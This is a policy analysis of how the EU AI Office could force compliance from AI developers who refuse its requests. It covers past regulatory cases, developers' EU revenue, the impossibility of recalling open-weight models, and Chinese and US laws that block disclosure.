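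OpenAI faced a similar order in Italy two years earlier, when it had no office in the EU either. On 31 March 2023 the privacy authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded subscribers there for the month. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

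The authority had not yet fined OpenAI, and OpenAI could have kept its website running, as DeepSeek later did. But OpenAI had paying customers in Italy, and regulators in other EU countries were starting to ask the same questions. Ignoring the order might have put its whole European business at risk.

### X, TikTok and Apple

The biggest platforms have Irish subsidiaries and large European revenues, so they cannot argue that EU law doesn't apply to them, and the Commission has European assets to seize if they lose in court.

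On 5 December 2025 the Commission decided two cases under the Digital Services Act. The first was the €120 million fine on X, partly for an inadequate public database of the advertisements it carries. The second concerned the same kind of database at TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owned. TikTok had offered to show each advertisement in full, update the database within 24 hours and add better search tools. The Commission made these promises binding and did not fine TikTok.

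X reacted very differently, closing the Commission's advertising account on the platform within days. In February 2026 it challenged the fine in the General Court, and US officials took its side. The case is still pending, and if the Commission loses, it will have to return any payment X has made. X's Irish subsidiary gives the Commission a good chance of eventually collecting the fine, but it has not made X cooperative.

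Yet X has given way in other disputes. In August 2024 the Irish privacy regulator went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X suspended the practice within days. In September it promised never to train Grok on the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the regulator dropped the case without a fine. Outsiders could not check what Grok had already learned from those posts.

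TikTok gave way even faster over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards in the EU. It also threatened daily penalties if TikTok did not hand over its risk assessment. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them for good, which ended the case after 105 days.

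In May 2025 the Irish privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China and gave it six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok took the regulator to court because engineers in China help run its service and cutting them off would be expensive.

An appeal of this kind can delay payment for years, because the Irish regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. The regulator can take just as long to reach a decision. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for breaches that had ended in February 2020, according to AFP's *EU fines Google 403 million euros for location data breach* (2026).

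Apple's case suggests that the threat of daily penalties can make a company change its behaviour when it has a European business to protect. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. It gave Apple 60 days to let app developers direct customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple challenged the fine in court but changed its terms on the last day, just before the Commission could start imposing daily penalties.

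### Whether assets matter more than the size of the fine

| Case | Office in the EU | Customers or users in the EU | Fine or penalty | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, privacy orders, 2022–2024 | No | No customers | €95.7 million | Had paid nothing by April 2025 and apparently kept the data |
| Locatefamily.com, no representative, 2020 | No | Users of a free site | €525,000 | No known payment or appointment |
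| Character.AI, several breaches, 2026 | No | Yes | €158,000 | Appointed a representative late |
| OpenAI, Italian privacy order, 2023 | No | Yes, some paying | None at that stage | Changed ChatGPT within four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italian privacy order, 2025 | No | Yes, mostly free | None with the order | Denied that EU law applied and kept its website running |
| DeepSeek, Italian consumer case, 2025 | No | Yes, mostly free | None | Accepted binding commitments |
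| X, posts used to train Grok, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None | Stopped using the posts |
| X, Digital Services Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | €120 million | Challenged the fine |
| TikTok, rewards, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None | Withdrew them |
| TikTok, advertising database, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None | Accepted binding commitments |
| TikTok, data transfers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | €530 million | Challenged the decision |
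| Apple, App Store terms, 2025 | Yes | Yes | €500 million | Changed the terms and challenged the fine |

In these cases, the size of the fine is a poor guide to whether companies changed their behaviour. Clearview's fines of almost €100 million have had hardly any effect, while the quickest changes came in cases with no fine. But this comparison is partly misleading, because regulators mostly fine companies that have not already given way. If TikTok had kept its rewards scheme, the Commission would probably have fined it, and the case would look like evidence that fines fail. A fair test would compare similar companies that faced different fines for the same breach, and these cases don't allow that.

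Having an office in the EU seems to make a company more likely to take part in proceedings. Every company with one took part, even if only to contest the case, whereas Clearview, one of the companies without one, did not respond in most of its cases. An office gives the regulator an address and assets to seize, so the company has a reason to hire lawyers.

However, OpenAI and Character.AI did at least some of what the Italian regulator wanted without having an office in the EU. Unlike Clearview, they had users in Europe whom they wanted to keep. Revenue and growth in the EU may therefore matter at least as much as assets there. The two factors are hard to separate, because companies tend to open offices where they have customers.

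How burdensome an order is may explain compliance better than a company's size or ownership. The best evidence comes from companies that appear in the table more than once, since their size and owners barely changed between cases. TikTok gave up a rewards scheme and improved its advertising database, but went to court over its data transfers. DeepSeek agreed to display warnings but not to change where it keeps data. If model developers behave the same way, the AI Office can expect most of them to publish a summary of their training data when it insists, but it should expect much more resistance to a demand for model weights or an order that delays a release.

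Twelve cases are too few to prove any of this, especially as five of them involve the same two companies. They are also only the cases that regulators chose to bring and journalists chose to report. The table would omit any small foreign company that quietly appointed a representative after one letter, which makes EU law look weaker than it is. It would also omit any that ignored a letter the regulator never followed up, which makes the law look stronger than it is.

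### How model developers differ from these companies

A developer that sells its model through an API resembles OpenAI in 2023 more than Clearview, because it has European customers, many of them businesses that want a lawful supplier. The Commission is also better placed to collect a fine than the Greek regulator was, because it can enforce one in any member state where it finds assets.

A laboratory that only publishes weights is more like Locatefamily.com, since it may earn nothing in the EU and have no contract with anyone there. European data protection laws applied directly to Clearview's customers, including police forces, so regulators could put pressure on them. The AI Act does not require a European business to check whether the developer of its model has complied. Such a laboratory may still care about its reputation or hope to sell to Europeans later, and DeepSeek's promises to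 the consumer regulator suggest that this can be enough to secure a request that takes little effort to meet.

Compliance is also much harder to check. Users could see that TikTok had removed its rewards, and researchers can test whether an advertising database works, but the public cannot see most of what the AI Office wants from developers. A developer that intends to stay in Europe may therefore have little reason to refuse openly, as Clearview did, when it can send a polite but incomplete reply.

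## What a refusing provider stands to lose in the EU market

The Commission's heaviest sanction is an order under Article 93 to take a model off the EU market. A developer with large European sales could lose far more from such an order than from a fine, while one that gives its weights away could lose almost nothing.

### What American developers earn in Europe

The leading American developers do not publish what their AI models earn in the EU, but Anthropic's IPO filing gives an upper limit for one of them. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 东方财富网. The EU's share must have been smaller, because that third also includes Britain, Japan and every other foreign market. The share may have changed since, as Anthropic said in November 2025 that Europe,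 the Middle East and Africa was its fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue more than nine times that of a year earlier.

Even a modest EU share of Anthropic's revenue would now be a lot of money. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the company's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's turnover for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion, and the maximum for a single fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. The table uses assumed EU shares to show how quickly a full exclusion from the EU would cost more than that.

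| Assumed EU share of revenue | EU revenue per quarter | Days until lost revenue equals the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.85 billion | 163 |
| 15% | $2.5 billion | 54 |
| 25% | $4.2 billion | 33 |

This somewhat exaggerates the damage. Anthropic would no longer pay for the computing power its lost customers used, and if the order covered only one model, the company could still sell them another. But unlike a one-time fine, an exclusion would add to the company's losses every day it lasted.

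OpenAI publishes no European revenue either, but the Digital Services Act requires it to publish user numbers. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, according to Travel Tomorrow. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) put the figure at about 159 million by April 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, four and a half times the figure 18 months earlier. The count leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching, and OpenAI warns against using it for purposes other than the Digital Services Act.

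Most of these people probably pay nothing, but OpenAI has started to earn money from free users too. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI startet Werbegeschäft in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would carry advertising in 31 European markets from 24 August.

Google and Meta earn much more in Europe, though mostly from advertising. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 shows revenue of $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 29% of its total. Meta said that the European Economic Area and Switzerland brought in 16% of its revenue that year. Google could still sell search advertisements if it withdrew Gemini, but it would have to replace Gemini in its search engine, office software and phones. Microsoft reports its revenue only for the United States and for all other countries together.

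These three companies also own data centres in the EU, including Google's in Finland and Belgium, Microsoft's in Ireland and the Netherlands, and Meta's in Sweden and Denmark. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, and their offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich are small compared with Google's or Microsoft's. Anthropic employed nearly 200 people in Europe in November 2025, including those in London and Zurich, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025). A developer subject to a market measure would mainly lose its European customers. The measure would not close its offices or data centres, and a server in Finland can serve customers elsewhere.

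### How much Europeans use Chinese models

The evidence on how widely companies use Chinese AI models looks contradictory. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, reports that German companies hardly use Chinese AI applications and that American providers are extending their lead. But Novinky's *Firmy přecházejí na levnější čínskou AI* (2026), a Czech news article, lists Siemens among the large companies switching to Chinese models because they are cheaper. Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) says Politico reported in October that a large German technology company had dropped France's Mistral for Chinese open models.

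Both may be right, because a company that buys software from a European supplier may not know that a Chinese model runs inside it, and so would not mention it in a survey. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) found that the French cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway and Germany's IONOS offer Alibaba's Qwen. Deutsche Telekom and Italy's Regolo also offer Chinese models, and Mistral itself sells access to GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A university computing centre in Göttingen provides DeepSeek and six Qwen models to researchers and students.

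Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of such use across the EU. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) states that Chinese models process more than half of the tokens consumed worldwide. That can only be an estimate, because outsiders cannot count what companies run on their own servers. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the low Western market share of DeepSeek's own services to friction with regulators.

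The AI Office's leverage depends largely on who gets the money a model makes in the EU. When a Scaleway customer pays to use Qwen, Scaleway earns the revenue, and under a standard open-source licence it owes Alibaba nothing. A Chinese model could therefore become very popular in Europe without its developer having much to lose there.

### Withdrawing a closed model

A developer can withdraw a closed model from its own API and chatbot within hours. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that sorting users by nationality was too difficult.

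An EU order would be easier to carry out because it would restrict access by location. The developer could block accounts with European billing addresses, connections from European networks and downloads from European app stores. Some people would bypass the block with a virtual private network. Most large companies would not risk this, and large companies bring in much of the developer's revenue.

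If a provider sells a model through a cloud company, withdrawing it from the EU also requires the cloud company to act. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds. For sales through Amazon, the weights may sit on Amazon's machines in Frankfurt, and Amazon has to remove the model from its catalogue. Removing it only from the Frankfurt data centre would not be enough, since a German customer could select a data centre in Virginia instead. Amazon would have to block EU customers from using the model in any of its data centres.

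The June episode suggests that cloud companies can act fast. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all selling Fable 5 when it became unavailable three days after its launch. But they had to worry about breaking US export law themselves, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes their position as uncertain. An Article 93 order, by contrast, would bind only the developer, which would have to rely on its contracts to make the cloud companies stop selling the model.

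Those contracts may not always allow it. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models until 2032, under terms the companies announced in October 2025. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI might have no right to stop Microsoft from selling it. Microsoft would probably cooperate anyway, given the size of its European business.

EU use of a model is harder to trace when the model is built into another company's product. Suppose a software company in Texas uses an American model to summarise legal documents and sells the service to law firms in Lisbon. All its requests reach the developer from servers in Texas, so the developer cannot tell which ones are for customers in Portugal. The developer could change its terms to forbid use of the model for EU customers, and cut off software companies that ignored the change. The law firms would then lose the service until the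 software company had switched it to another model and retested it.

### Why an open-weight model cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete them from its own page on a download site and stop offering the model through its API, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made. Users also publish compressed and retrained versions under new names, often within days of a release.

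The developer may not even have the legal right to demand the copies back. Many Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the software. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no termination provision. If the Commission ordered Alibaba to recall an Apache-licensed Qwen model, OVHcloud could lawfully keep running it, and Alibaba could do little more than ask it to stop.

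An order could still have some effect on later versions, because Europeans' existing copies would slowly become outdated if the developer stopped publishing new models for them. But they could download the new weights just as easily from a site outside the EU, unless the developer kept the model closed everywhere.

This is a good reason to examine an open model before its release, when a request to withhold it could still work. But the AI Office would need to know about the model in advance, and a developer that ignores the AI Act is unlikely to notify the Commission about its training compute.

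### The companies that distribute and use the model

If a developer refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission could try to stop other companies from supplying it to Europeans. But the AI Act gives the Commission no general power to do this and places no duties on a model's importers or distributors.

The Digital Services Act covers some of these companies. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) counts app stores among the online marketplaces under that law. But a notice of illegal content only obliges a store to consider removing an app, as Berlin's complaint about DeepSeek showed. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act covers official orders to remove illegal content, but each order needs a basis in another law, and the AI Act provides none against an app store or a download site.

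Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models, would be in a similar position. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough that a model's weights might qualify once the Commission had ordered the model off the market. A host that knows about illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability, but a separate law would still have to make Hugging Face liable for storing the file. The company has an office in Paris and would probably cooperate. Users could then download the model from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site.

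The largest gap in enforcement is European cloud companies that run open models themselves. The Digital Services Act's notice rules cover material that a service stores for its users, but OVHcloud selected Qwen and runs it as its own product. Hosting Qwen also does not make OVHcloud the model's provider.

Companies that build products on a model have their own duties, because their products are AI systems. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, if a serious risk remains and nothing else works, an authority can also have online content removed and then require internet companies to restrict access to the site. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, but gives model providers only the procedural rights in it.

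A national authority could therefore act against a chatbot built on a Chinese model, but it would have to show that the chatbot itself was dangerous or broke the rules. It could not order the chatbot's withdrawal just because the laboratory in Hangzhou had never published a summary of its training data. It would also have to show this separately for each product, and many member states were late in appointing their authorities.

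The Commission has more options against OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the service must meet the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA) by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May (2026). Refusing to hand over a model's weights under the AI Act would not in itself breach the DSA. But the Commission could ask some of the same questions when it checks ChatGPT's risk assessment, this time backed by inspections and daily penalties.

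The AI Office might gain more power if a Chinese laboratory obeyed a withdrawal order than if it ignored one. If the laboratory clearly excluded the EU from then on, a European company that later built the model into a product could become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. But the guidelines were not written for this situation, and it is doubtful that a new exclusion could affect copies under an irrevocable licence. Amending the AI Act to give importers and distributors of models duties, as it already does for systems, would be more reliable.

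Until then the Commission can issue a public warning, which might be quite effective. OVHcloud, Scaleway and IONOS sell to governments, banks and hospitals as trustworthy European alternatives. They would find it awkward to keep offering a model the Commission had called dangerous, but would have much less reason to drop one over missing paperwork.

### Products that companies have withheld from Europe

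Some companies have temporarily withheld AI products from the EU, which suggests that they can do without European customers for a while.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 |
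| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

Companies often blamed EU law for these delays. Google postponed Bard after questions from the Irish privacy regulator, and Apple cited the Digital Markets Act. None of the delays in the table resulted from the rules on general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. Some would have happened anyway, because companies often launch first in the United States to limit demand and fix faults.

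All five products arrived, after delays of between two and eighteen months. The companies evidently wanted the European market enough to adapt their products or wait for regulators. A delay also harms a company less than an exclusion, because a delay loses it future customers rather than existing ones who have built their work around the product.

Meta went further with its open-weight models. The terms for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, give no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. It still allowed Europeans to use finished products built on these models, so it gave up less of the market than it would have with a full ban. It also charged most users nothing for Llama, so it lost little revenue from the exclusion.

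Europe has also waited for the most powerful models for other reasons. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to some private companies in April 2026, and ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Confidentially Submitted IPO Documents* reports that it took several weeks of talks before the Commission could welcome "potential future access". Although the concern there was security, the case shows that a developer can make the EU wait for something it wants, which gives the developer some leverage.

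### What an exclusion would cost the EU

European companies depend heavily on American models. Only one in ten German companies uses a European model, according to *Europas KI-Problem* (2026), and most rely on providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents now produce more than half of the output on its business platforms in the EU. If a company uses agents to handle invoices or maintain software, a sudden withdrawal of the model interrupts that work.

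European alternatives exist but are weaker. Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026 and described it as the strongest open-weight model from outside China, implying that a Chinese model is stronger. After the American order in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, but that Europe had "no real answer". A ban can also make the EU more dependent on other foreign providers. *DeepSeek One Year Later* argues that keeping DeepSeek out of Europe may simply strengthen the Americans.

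Developers know all this, so a threat to ban every leading American model is hard to believe. A threat to ban one of them is more credible. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. If the Commission excluded Anthropic, many customers could switch to OpenAI or Google within weeks. Switching would reduce the harm to Europe but increase the harm to Anthropic, which might not get those customers back. The threat would be much weaker if the American companies refused together.

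The Commission can also choose a less harmful measure, such as restricting sales to new customers or giving existing ones six months to leave. Acting before a model's release would disrupt European businesses least, because none of them depends on it yet. A developer that expects to earn billions from its next model has a lot to lose from even a short delay, particularly if its competitors are launching theirs. But the developer can argue that the AI Act does not apply to the model until it is on the market.

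### Two laboratories that refuse

Suppose two laboratories whose models carry systemic risk refuse to give the AI Office their safety test records. The American one gets 15% of its $50 billion turnover from the EU and sells a closed model. The Chinese one gets 1% of its $100 million turnover from the EU and publishes its model's weights.

| Step | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
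| It refuses the request | European customers ask whether they can still rely on the model | Few Europeans notice |
| The Commission fines it | Up to $1.5 billion, with some assets in the EU to seize | Up to €15 million, with little or nothing to seize |
| The Commission orders it to withdraw the model | It stands to lose up to $7.5 billion a year | It stands to lose up to $1 million a year |
| It obeys | European customers lose access within hours | It deletes its own upload, and European hosts keep their copies |
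| It disobeys | The Commission can fine it again and try to collect from its EU assets | The Commission can fine it again, with little prospect of payment |

The American laboratory's decision depends on how likely it thinks a withdrawal order is. If it sees a 10% chance of a one-year exclusion, its expected loss is:

0.10 × $7.5 billion = $750 million

The laboratory's expected loss from exclusion from the EU market is far more than the cost of preparing the records, so it should hand them over unless they contain something very damaging. If it believes the Commission would never exclude it, that expected loss is zero and only the fine matters. For the Chinese laboratory, a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which a European law firm might charge to prepare the answer.

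The AI Office at least needs less from the Chinese laboratory. Stanciuc reports that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is already testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers without asking the developers for special access. If the centre finds a serious danger, the Commission can warn European hosts, but the weights will still be on the internet.

Some Chinese developers have more at stake. Alibaba owns the shopping site AliExpress, which has tens of millions of European customers, and runs a cloud data centre in Frankfurt. An order against Alibaba's Qwen models would not apply to AliExpress, but the company has good reason to stay on reasonable terms with the Commission, which also supervises that site. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, largely from consumer apps, and would lose paying users if European app stores removed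 those apps.

If a small laboratory later decides to sell a paid service to German manufacturers, their lawyers will ask about the unpaid fine and the withdrawal order, and the laboratory may have to settle with the Commission before anyone signs a contract.

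## How US and Chinese law and governments could block compliance

A government may forbid a developer to answer the AI Office, even if the developer wants to. By early December 2026, no AI developer had publicly refused a request on these grounds. But since May, China has banned cooperation with parts of two other EU investigations, and in June a US order caused the EU's cybersecurity agency to lose access to an American model.

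### The Nuctech case

The closest EU ruling concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, Commission officials arrived unannounced at its subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam to look for evidence of Chinese state subsidies. They were acting under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which targets non-EU subsidies that distort competition in the EU. The officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China and argued that handing them over would break Chinese law.

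The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the requests. The court's president refused in August 2024, in the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), for several reasons:

- The Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU when their conduct may substantially affect the EU market. Otherwise companies could thwart investigations by storing their data abroad.
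- EU law, not Chinese law, decides whether a Commission request is valid. A company that chooses to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's rules to resist it.
- The subsidiaries had not shown that they were unable to open the emails, for instance from laptops in their own offices, or why the Chinese laws applied to them.
- They had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and received a refusal.

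The Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in March 2025. *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the judge treated possible Chinese fines as financial damage, which can be compensated later. The judge found the companies' warnings about criminal penalties and lost licences too uncertain or unsupported by evidence.

Both rulings are provisional and do not bind the General Court in the main case. That court held a hearing in April 2026, had not ruled by mid-June and apparently still has not. Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* that Nuctech told the judges it had handed over digital information "under duress", despite the risk of breaking Chinese law. The judges asked whether the way the company had organised its own computer systems might undermine EU enforcement.

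### What the ruling means for a laboratory with no EU subsidiary

The ruling on jurisdiction helps the Commission against an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that offers its model in Europe, but the rest of the decision helps much less. Nuctech's employees used the mailboxes every day in offices that the Commission could search, whereas the laboratory has no such offices, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power to search a model provider's premises anyway. The laboratory could also easily explain why Chinese law applied to it. It could then ask the Chinese authorities for permission and keep the refusal as evidence, which the Nuctech companies had not shown they had done.

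A refusal from Beijing probably wouldn't make the Commission's request unlawful, but it could reduce or even prevent a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a laboratory that had tried every lawful way to comply could argue that its breach was neither. The Court of Justice has not settled how far this defence goes. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters accused of fixing prices in Europe pointed out that US law allowed export cartels. The Court answered that US law did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both laws. It therefore did not have to decide what happens when a company cannot obey both.

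An authorised representative would improve the Commission's position. If the representative keeps its copy of the technical documentation in Frankfurt, it can open it as easily as Nuctech's staff could open their email, and the main Chinese restriction would not apply because it covers only data stored in China. The laboratory would still need permission to provide the weights or full training logs.

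### Which Chinese laws restrict disclosure

The broadest restriction is Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law, which bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, which includes model weights, source code and test results. In Chinese usage, law enforcement includes regulation by administrative agencies, so the AI Office would probably count as a law-enforcement body.

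Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law is a similar rule for personal information. The state secrets law applies only to information that the state has classified, but its penalties are the harshest. In the Nuctech case, the companies cited prison sentences of up to seven years.

| Chinese rules | Do they cover weights and source code? | Do they cover training and test records? |
|---|---|---|
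| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, if stored in China | Yes, if stored in China |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Rarely | Yes, if they identify people, as user chats and staff emails often do |
| State secrets law, Article 28 | Only if they contain state secrets | Only if they contain state secrets, for example from military work |
| Technology export controls | Possibly, if the technology is on the government's list | Possibly, for detailed technical documents |
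| Regulations of April 2026 on foreign jurisdiction | Only if the government has named the EU measure | Only if the government has named the EU measure |

None of these rules stops the AI Office from examining weights that a Chinese laboratory has already published. They should also have little effect on the public summary of training content, since publishing a summary is not giving stored data to a foreign authority. They do matter for closed models and for the records behind open ones.

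Technology export controls are the hardest to apply. China keeps a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology and some speech technology to the list. The 2025 version has no general entry for large language models. The rules also concern transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and a regulator's inspection is not obviously any of these. But the authorities can read the rules broadly. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, complied with these and other export rules.

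The maximum fine for a company that breaks Article 36 is 5 million yuan (about €600,000), far below the AI Act's €15 million. But a laboratory will almost certainly obey the Chinese authorities before the Commission, because they can actually collect their fine and can also suspend its business or revoke its licence.

### China's orders against EU investigations

On 13 April 2026 China's government, the State Council, issued regulations against what it considers improper uses of foreign law. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) explains the regulations and includes an English translation. The government first decides whether a foreign measure breaks international law, lacks a proper connection with the foreign country or harms Chinese interests. If it announces that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so.

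China's Ministry of Justice first used the regulations on 15 May, in an order against the EU's demands for information in the Nuctech case. As translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), the ministry accused the EU of "arbitrarily demanding broad and unnecessary information located within China". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) interprets the order as allowing Nuctech's EU subsidiaries to supply their own data, but not their Chinese parent's.

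A second order followed on 19 August, over the Commission's review of the Chinese retailer JD.com and its purchase of Ceconomy, the German owner of MediaMarkt. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the Commission had opened its in-depth investigation on 28 May. China took two years to respond formally to the Nuctech raids but less than three months in this case, so it could probably act against an AI Office request before a model evaluation was over.

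Neither order covers the AI Act, and both concern a single investigation. A Chinese developer that received one of the AI Office's letters this autumn was therefore not under a ban of this kind, though Article 36 still applied to data it stored in China. The developer could have asked its government to forbid it to answer, because the regulations let companies and individuals propose that the government examine a foreign measure. EU judges would probably have little sympathy for a company that relied on a ban it had requested.

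Under Article 6 of the regulations, a Chinese citizen or organisation that has to comply with a banned measure can apply for approval, explaining why and to what extent it must comply. The article does not offer this option to foreigners, so a German firm representing a Chinese laboratory would have to rely on the laboratory to apply.

Squire Patton Boggs argues that the real targets of the Nuctech order are third parties whose help the Commission needs, such as banks, lawyers and IT companies. Those that help carry out a banned measure risk losing access to Chinese customers, data and visas, and the Chinese government can freeze their assets in China. A law firm with an office in Shanghai might therefore decline to help a laboratory answer the AI Office, even if the laboratory wanted to answer.

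The orders have not stopped the Commission from finishing a case. On 3 November it approved the JD.com purchase with conditions, after finding that the company had received Chinese subsidies that could distort the EU market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). This is weak evidence that China's order failed, because the Commission had set out its objections on 22 July, four weeks before the order, and may by then have had most of what it needed.

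### What the Commission can do when information is missing

Chinese companies and banks have often withheld information from EU trade investigators, citing confidentiality. Geopolitechs lists cases from 2010 onwards involving coated paper, solar panels, steel and glass-fibre fabrics. In the coated-paper case, banks did not hand over all their loan records, so the Commission used higher interest rates from elsewhere to calculate the subsidy. The EU courts largely supported this approach, and companies that could not answer because of Chinese law were treated much like companies that refused to.

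The AI Office cannot simply copy this method, because EU trade law expressly lets the Commission decide on the "facts available" when a company does not cooperate, and the AI Act has no such rule. The method also suits subsidies better than safety. The Commission can replace a missing interest rate with one from another market, but other companies' records would not show whether a particular model will help someone build a weapon. The Commission would need other evidence of the danger, or would have to restrict the model only because nobody could check it.

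The EU has similar laws itself, which weakens its objections to such laws elsewhere. Its 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, and Article 48 of the GDPR restricts handing over personal data to foreign courts and authorities. Other countries give such European restrictions little weight. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosing documents did not prevent American judges from ordering a French aircraft maker to produce them. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have thus given priority to their own procedures, so a company facing conflicting laws must break one to comply with the other.

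### How the United States restricted two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

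The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected users, has some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration the company saw had found only minor software flaws that other public models could find too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

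The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had regularly used such notices for semiconductor exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

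The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions in it. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners and named no such use. The other allows temporary controls on new technology that is essential to national security. More importantly, both provisions apply only to exports. Someone who sends a question to a chatbot never sees its weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover.

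A Florentine designer who asked Fable 5 for advice on fonts probably did not receive an export. According to Gizmodo, former Commerce Department adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the dispute ended, apparently before a court ruled on it.

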